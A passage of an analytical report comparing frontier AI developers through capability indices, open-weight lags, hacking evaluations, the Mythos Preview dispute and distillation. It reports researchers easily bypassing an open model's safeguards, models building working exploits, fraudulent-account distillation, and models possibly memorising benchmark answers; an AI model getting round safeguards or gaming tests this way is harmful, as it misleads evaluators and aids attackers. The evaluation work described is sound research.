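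Overlap between the intervals is a weak test of the models' order and makes it look more doubtful than it is. Most of the intervals reach about twice as far above the score as below it. This suggests that some of the uncertainty is about the scale as a whole and would move all the scores up or down together, leaving the gaps between them much the same.

Sacks also wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier. If he counted Meta as the fifth, the scores don't support his claim. In the October 2025 version of Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5, more than 16 points below GPT-5 and about level with the model Anthropic released in October 2024.

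That version also made Anthropic look much weaker, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 140.5, almost 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and by the following June the gap had shrunk to 5.7 points, although neither model had changed. So anyone checking Sacks's claim against the index in the autumn of 2025 would have found less parity than they would now.

Neither Arena nor the ECI can be used to test his statement that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability. The ECI, like Arena, has no natural zero, so dividing Qwen3's 145 by GPT-5's 150 does not show that the open model had 97 percent of the ability.

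### How quickly rivals catch up

On Epoch's scores, Google passed GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, 103 days after GPT-5's release. Anthropic came within half a point with Claude Opus 4.5 after 109 days and passed GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.6 after 182 days. Open-weight models passed GPT-5 in April 2026, about eight months after its release.

Other lags were much shorter. OpenAI took 23 days to pass Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and their scores differ by 0.3 points. Among the companies most people would call leaders, the lag has ranged from nothing to half a year, and a single number would hide most of this variation.

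Turnover at the top seems to support Sacks more strongly. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took this as a sign that competition had become much fiercer, and noted that each new leader now improves on the last by less than in GPT-4's time.

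But Epoch counted models, and Sacks's argument is about companies. The Decoder wrote that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, but in several of these changes OpenAI replaced one of its own models with another. OpenAI took the lead with o1-mini on September 12, 2024, replaced it with o1 in December, and stayed ahead until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, 194 days after o1-mini took the lead. OpenAI regained the lead with o3-pro on June 10, 2025, and kept it for at least four months with GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro. When Sacks wrote that companies kept leapfrogging one another, the most recent change at the top of this index had been OpenAI replacing its own model.

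A count of leaders is also sensitive to tiny differences. Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change at the top, and acknowledges that some of these increases are smaller than the margin of error. A tiny shortfall can also keep a model from being counted as the leader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, just below the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so Epoch recorded no change of leader, though nobody could say with confidence which model was better.

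High turnover shows that no single model stays ahead for long. It is weaker evidence that companies are closely matched, because one dominant company releasing a better model every seven weeks would produce the same median.

### The gap between open and closed models

Analysts have measured the lag of open-weight models more carefully than the lags among the leading companies. The open-weight lag also matters more for the second version of the argument, which depends on developers not covered by the rules being nearly as capable as those that are.

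In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2023. The gap sometimes closed. For several weeks in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI then repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It considered the closed model not significantly better if the open model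 beat it in at least 5 percent of these trials.

This rule favors open models. An open model that beats an older closed model in only 10 percent of the trials is probably still behind it, but the rule counts the two as level. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

The increase from three months to four may not be a real change. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch calculated it by averaging over levels of ability, whereas the later estimate averages over days. On this evidence, open models were not catching up between 2023 and the spring of 2026, and it's unclear whether they were falling further behind.

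On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Those gaps correspond to win rates of 73, 51 and 57 percent for the closed model. Stanford HAI attributes the reversal to closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

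Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, more easily than to a private one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The analysis had only about 110 data points, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

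Lags also vary by skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, which is close to Epoch's general figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

Analysts also disagree about when open models came closest. On Arena, the gap was smallest in August 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the low point around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the smallest lag, 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026. It found the largest, almost ten months, for DeepSeek V3, which came out a few weeks before R1. A single release can change the lag by months, so a selective choice of dates can show either convergence or divergence.

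### New tests in October 2026

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, has been the most quoted ranking of 2026. For most of the year it showed open models getting closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the end of April. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 4 points behind the leader. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described it as likely to be the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1.

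Moonshot announced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The software developer Simon Willison reported that it scored 55 on the index, 3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 ahead of both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before.

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, in which 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46, so the gap between them grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had been level with GPT-6 Astra, was now 7 points behind it, at 50 to 57.

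One explanation is that Moonshot had tuned its model to the public tests. Another is that the new tests are harder, and harder tests separate models that score about the same on easy ones. The drop in Google's position suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, because Gemini is a closed model from one of the largest laboratories. Either way, some of the apparent parity in early October came from the choice of tests.

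These revisions also make it unsafe to compare Intelligence Index scores from different months. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on September 1, the highest it had ever measured. Willison's figure for the same model in October was 53, and the model scores 50 on the new version of the index (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*). Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November and leads the new version with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Comparing the published headline scores would show a fall from 66 to 65, even though Anthropic gained 15 points on the same tests in under three months.

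Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index with a constant scale for tracking progress over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) used it to estimate how far open-weight models lagged as of December 3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

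A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 to 93 days behind a month later. The lag at release is a fairer comparison, and Raschka also calculated it for earlier models: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. There is no steady trend. R1, the model that did most to start the debate about parity, was further behind at release than Llama had been six months earlier.

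Raschka's figure of three months is compatible with the wide gap in Intelligence Index scores. Kimi's October score of 46 is 19 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, but only 4 points below that of the model Anthropic had released in September. The frontier moved so fast in the autumn of 2026 that a short lag meant a large difference in ability, as in the example of the rival who is always one month late.

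### Which companies are close

The tightest cluster on the ECI came in April 2026, eight months after Sacks's post. For about two weeks, the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta scored between 154.6 and 157.9, a narrower range than that of the four companies in the August 2025 table. Meta had recovered from its long slump with Llama by releasing a closed model, Muse Spark.

By June, the four developers had split into two pairs about 6 points apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on April 23, and Anthropic reached almost the same level in June with Claude Fable 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stood at 155.1 and Muse Spark at 154.6.

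Whether xAI was almost tied for first place or far behind in the spring of 2026 depends on the measure. In March, Arena's voters rated its best model second in the world, 8 points behind Anthropic's, a gap that corresponds to a 51 percent win rate for Anthropic. In April, xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, which scores 148.9 on the ECI, 9 points behind OpenAI's best model at the time and slightly below GPT-5 from the previous summer. By September, xAI's Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, both 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

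Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed close. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it about 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. The gap between the top two companies was 2 points in July, 5 at the start of September and 1 in late October. By then Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, and the best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Argon, was 8 points behind the leader. Which company leads depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though they found it weak at software engineering. They also considered Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement, so Google may be closer than it looked in October.

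The co-chairs' introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another". That still fairly describes the general scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it did not fit the October scores of five American companies taken together. Premise 1 is therefore true of a smaller group than Sacks had in mind. Two companies level with each other and ahead of the rest would look more like the duopoly he worried about in November 2025 than the open competition he had praised in August.

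## What scores of released models leave out

The scores above measure only the general ability of released models. The laws mostly concern narrower abilities, such as giving expert help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, and some of their requirements also apply to unreleased models. Developers whose released models have similar general ability can still differ widely in these narrower abilities and in what their unreleased models can do.

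Outsiders know most about how well models can hack, which they can test on simulated networks and old software flaws. They know much less about whether one developer's model is better than another's at helping to build a weapon.

### How far followers trail in hacking

In October 2026, Barry and Jaeho Lee estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in hacking. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, had found in May that the general lag was four months. Barry and Lee used the Cyber-ECI, a version of Epoch's general index that combines only hacking tests. The Cyber-ECI started with about fifteen tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In some, a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. In others, it attacks a simulated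 company network or builds an exploit, which is code that uses a known flaw, often to run the attacker's own program on someone else's machine.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, turned a score into a lag by finding when closed models had reached the same level. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison, as the general lags do. In August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the same scores would have given a lag of four or five months.

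The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached similar figures in July with its own tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the older GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older than it on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. On a cyber range, a simulated network to attack from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models were catching up in hacking while Epoch's general index showed no such trend.

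On December 8, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the Chinese open-weight model did about as well on three new hacking ranges as a model Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. In early December, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind in general ability, compared with perhaps six months in hacking. The six-month figure could be too high, since Kimi might also match a model from July.

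The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found the opposite order for GLM-5.2, which it evaluated soon after the model's release in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. So it isn't settled whether hacking ability takes longer to spread than general ability.

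The difference is much clearer in the scores themselves. These are CAISI's results, in percent:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
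| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for a browser engine | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored within 5 points of both American models on the mathematics and science tests in the table, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploit building. A lag of only four months can leave a gap this wide because frontier hacking ability jumped in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and a developer four months behind had not yet made that jump.

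UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the same pattern when they jointly tested Kimi K3, the July model that came within 4 points of the leader on Artificial Analysis' general index. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for steps toward an exploit. It did not reach the most serious step, running any code the attacker likes on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. One possible reason, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses, is that developers who train on a stronger model's outputs can copy its general ability but not the hacking skills it refuses to show.

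These tests measure what a model can do when its developer lifts restrictions. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, which the public can't do. GLM-5.2 never refused to work on an exploit in CAISI's tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is in line with CAISI's. The gap in what an ordinary attacker can use is therefore smaller than the measured gap. The measured gap is more relevant to accidents inside a company, where staff may work with unrestricted models.

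A model can also trail the leaders and still be dangerous. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per exploit.

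### Benchmarks that hide a gap

A benchmark can make two models look equal even in the ability it is meant to test. The simplest reason is saturation, which happens when the test is too easy for both models. On CAISI's ability scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. On an easy test, the leader's odds on each question might be 1,000 to 1 and the other model's 100 to 1, so they score 99.9 and 99.0 percent and look equal. On a hard test, where the same two models have odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, they score 50 and 9 percent.

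Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's tests with the video game Slay the Spire, the best models now win over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent and GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent, while the other models tested won almost none.

In a less innocent example, Z.ai reported at the launch of GLM-5.3 that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test in which a model must crash a program using a flaw described to it. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym essentially saturated. The instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, and frontier models can crash the program more than 95 percent of the time if any flaw counts.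 Differences between the top scores may therefore depend on how a model reads the instructions.

Followers can also raise their scores by training for a particular test. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, an unpublished test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on PortBench.

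That comparison doesn't prove that Z.ai trained for the public test, since the two tests involve different work. Opus 4.8 also dropped relative to GPT-5.5 on PortBench, from 6 points ahead to 17 behind. The hacking tests in CAISI's table are public, yet GLM-5.2 did badly on them too. The difficulty and secrecy of the tests probably each explain part of the pattern.

Testing models on fresh tasks avoids the problem of their having seen the material before. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building interactive data tools, with one attempt at each and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, while the open-weight models struggled even when the task was well defined. The trial was small, but its results agree with the previous section's analysis of public and private benchmarks.

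Flawed benchmarks can also favor the leader. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified and found serious faults in about 82 of those it audited (59 percent). *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, points out that a model that failed all the faulty problems would score at most 83.6 percent. Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed more than half of them, possibly by remembering solutions from its training data. Anthropic denied that memorization was the main reason for the model's improvement.

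In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with saturation by using different tests for each period. They divided the history of language models into three eras and averaged a few benchmarks from each, with the best result on each benchmark set to 100. They then measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools). They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

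Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and a model that catches up with the first model of an era may still be behind the frontier. By the time the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and announced Mythos Preview. The choice of tests doesn't fully explain the results, though. SemiAnalysis found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, and CAISI, using different tests, judged the two models about equal.

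Cloutier and colleagues have doubts about their own scores. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their average, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model, and partly to the fact that developers can easily train on imitations of public benchmark tasks. One firm's preference is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results on the fresh tasks.

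Arena's ratings have a different weakness as a measure of hacking ability, because very few of its voters are likely to ask for a working exploit or to know whether they have received one.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic thought the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made general release too dangerous. Instead, it gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software first. According to Fasano and colleagues, the program found more than 10,000 flaws.

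Rankings of released models left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been announced but not released. In April's tight cluster of scores on Epoch's general index, the highest was 157.9. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 160.4 or 161.5, depending on the choice of benchmarks, which would have put Anthropic 2 to 4 points ahead of the cluster. But OpenAI probably had a model of similar strength when Anthropic made its announcement, since it released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, on April 23. Comparing one company's unreleased model with another's released one is as misleading as ignoring unreleased models.

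Analysts disagreed most about hacking. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in its cyber index since early 2025, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* had earlier put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead, and called them essentially tied.

Much of the disagreement comes from AISI having tested two versions of Claude Mythos. The early version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* relied on those results. In mid-May, AISI published results for a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Shah wrote that Mythos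 appeared to have gained new capabilities. Epoch instead attributes the difference to AISI having tested the weaker version first, and says Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger one since April 7.

The choice of tests also matters. *How good is Mythos?* cited CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a big jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent there and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Epoch thinks both scores were close to the highest the test allows. It added ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer and harder tests of exploit building, which account for a good part of the lead it found.

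Epoch had the better evidence, mainly because it had the right version of the model. CAISI's later results also support a lead for Mythos Preview, but only in one kind of hacking. It was 16 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and 5 points behind on hacking puzzles, a gap small enough to be chance. Epoch doubts that Mythos Preview was a great advance in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Flaw reports from 21 large organizations rose steeply in April and May, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of those flaws with the same spending.

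The seven-month figure measures how far Mythos Preview was ahead of a trend line, not its lead over the nearest rival. Its 90 percent interval runs from 3 to 13 months, while the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1 to 5. Subtracting one central estimate from the other gives Mythos Preview a lead of four or five months over GPT-5.5. By October, Epoch's cyber index had Mythos Preview at 165 and GPT-5.5 at 162, a gap of less than two months at that year's pace of progress. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper for the same amount of text, so an attacker with a fixed budget might have done better with it, at least for some tasks.

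The public knows about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it. Companies often have models for months before anyone outside hears of them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 before releasing it. They suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, in which case it took another 114 days to release Claude Fable 5.

Such delays can make followers look closer than they are. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The release dates are three months apart, but the follower reached that ability seven months later. Cloutier and colleagues reply that these delays are nothing new, so they can't explain why the catch-up time has fallen. That is a fair answer about the trend, but release dates can still understate the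 lag at any given moment.

Released models would also be poor evidence about whether the takeoff that Sacks argued against was happening, because a company whose newest model had started to speed up its research might well prefer to use the model internally rather than sell it.

### The same discoveries at two companies

Two events in late 2026 gave outsiders some idea of how the leading developers compare outside benchmarks. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers like the determinant, but without the minus signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the proofs establish that no method using a reasonable (polynomial) number of additions and multiplications can compute the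 permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that both companies also supplied versions for the proof checker Lean.

In early December, the same two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

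Such discoveries have an advantage over benchmarks for comparing developers, because an unsolved problem has no answer key to memorize and no model can be close to the maximum score. If Anthropic or OpenAI had been a year ahead of the other, it would be surprising for both to have the same two results by early December. This is probably the best public evidence that their unreleased models, like their released ones, are close in capability.

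The dates could easily hide a difference of a month or two between the companies. A company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to release it within hours of its rival, so one of them may have had its proof weeks earlier. The cryptography announcement was joint, so its date doesn't show who found the weaknesses first.

The two events also suggest that everyone else is further behind, but only because other developers haven't announced similar results. Their silence is some evidence in the case of VP ≠ VNP, because a company that had proved it would want the credit. It is much weaker evidence in the case of cryptography, because a company or government that found such a weakness might have strong reasons to keep it secret.

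Scores of released models support the same division for open-weight developers but leave Google's position unclear. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above the best open-weight model. They also tied on the general index, at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 3 points behind, as close as Google had come to the lead since February.

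## Why developers stay close, and whether it will last

According to premise 2, the leading developers will stay close in capability. Whether this is true matters more to lawmakers than any current ranking, because a statute usually outlasts several generations of models. Since 2023, rivals have mostly caught up within months, but that record is a guide to the future only if the conditions that let them catch up still exist.

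### How a follower catches up

A follower already knows that a capability is achievable, which the leader did not know at the same stage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

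Published methods used to make it easier for developers to stay close. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought better methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Chinese developers still publish many of their advances, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and American companies can read about them too.

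An improvement that everyone shares doesn't close the gap between developers. If a new method halves the computing power everyone needs, a developer with ten times its rival's computing power still has ten times as much. Epoch AI therefore considers whether each way of catching up helps followers more than leaders, and doubts that copied methods or staff moves give followers much of an advantage. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies, but the richest developers also hire people away from everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

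Shared chip suppliers have a similar effect. When Nvidia sells a chip that performs twice as many operations per dollar, training gets cheaper for all its customers. But Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers.

### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it mainly helps whoever is behind. The follower sends the stronger model many tasks, keeps the good answers (preferably with the reasoning written out), and trains its own model to predict them. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write the examples. It also lets a company that can't buy enough chips pay to use someone else's.

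Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at 44.8 million exchanges or more and notes that these are Anthropic's allegations.

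The developers' shares of these totals differ greatly. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert judges that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax together may have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion in the comparable stage of training.

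The benefit of such data to a follower is harder to measure. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and Epoch AI compares their scores. On GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Distillation can therefore transfer a good deal of ability, but it transfers less to a small model. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can use distillation to shrink the gap several-fold but not close it.

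Some researchers who train models think even this overstates distillation's role. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model has to learn from its own attempts at these tasks, so another model's answers can only get it started. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without that start, though less efficiently. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation is becoming less important, and expects it to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics. He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs.

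Beren and Lambert have both used other developers' models to make training data, so they have a stake in the practice too. But some evidence supports them. Leading models refuse many hacking requests, so training on their answers adds little hacking ability, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about six months behind them at hacking. It must have gained some of that ability another way, perhaps as a by-product of training on ordinary programming.

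Copying also happens in the other direction. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Even a follower that copied nothing from a particular rival would find it cheaper each year to reach a given level of ability. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in computing power. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance is therefore

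p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the richest developer's, buys higher performance.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a middling company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to abilities that the other two lack. Access to each ability spreads, but the three still gain it in the same order. If more performance stops being useful, however, as happened with reading handwritten digits, the others catch up with the leader.

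Suppose a leader has just trained a model for $1 billion, and a follower has $100 million. The follower has to wait until training such a model costs a tenth as much. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

t = log 10 / log r

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the follower waits one year. Cheaper chips shorten the wait. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, which multiplies r by 1.41.

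| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Wait if chips get no cheaper | Wait if chips improve at the older rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch's range) | 40 months | 27 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 19 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch's best guess) | 12 months | 10 months |
| 50-fold (high end) | 7 months | 6.5 months |

The middle column may be closer to the truth in 2026. Second Thoughts reports that demand has pushed up the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a four-year-old chip that had been getting cheaper.

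The rate of software progress is much more uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold by looking only at the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found anything from twofold to 400-fold by comparing individual models directly, a method it calls quite unreliable. Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used, and some models do better on benchmarks than in real work, which would make progress look faster than it was.

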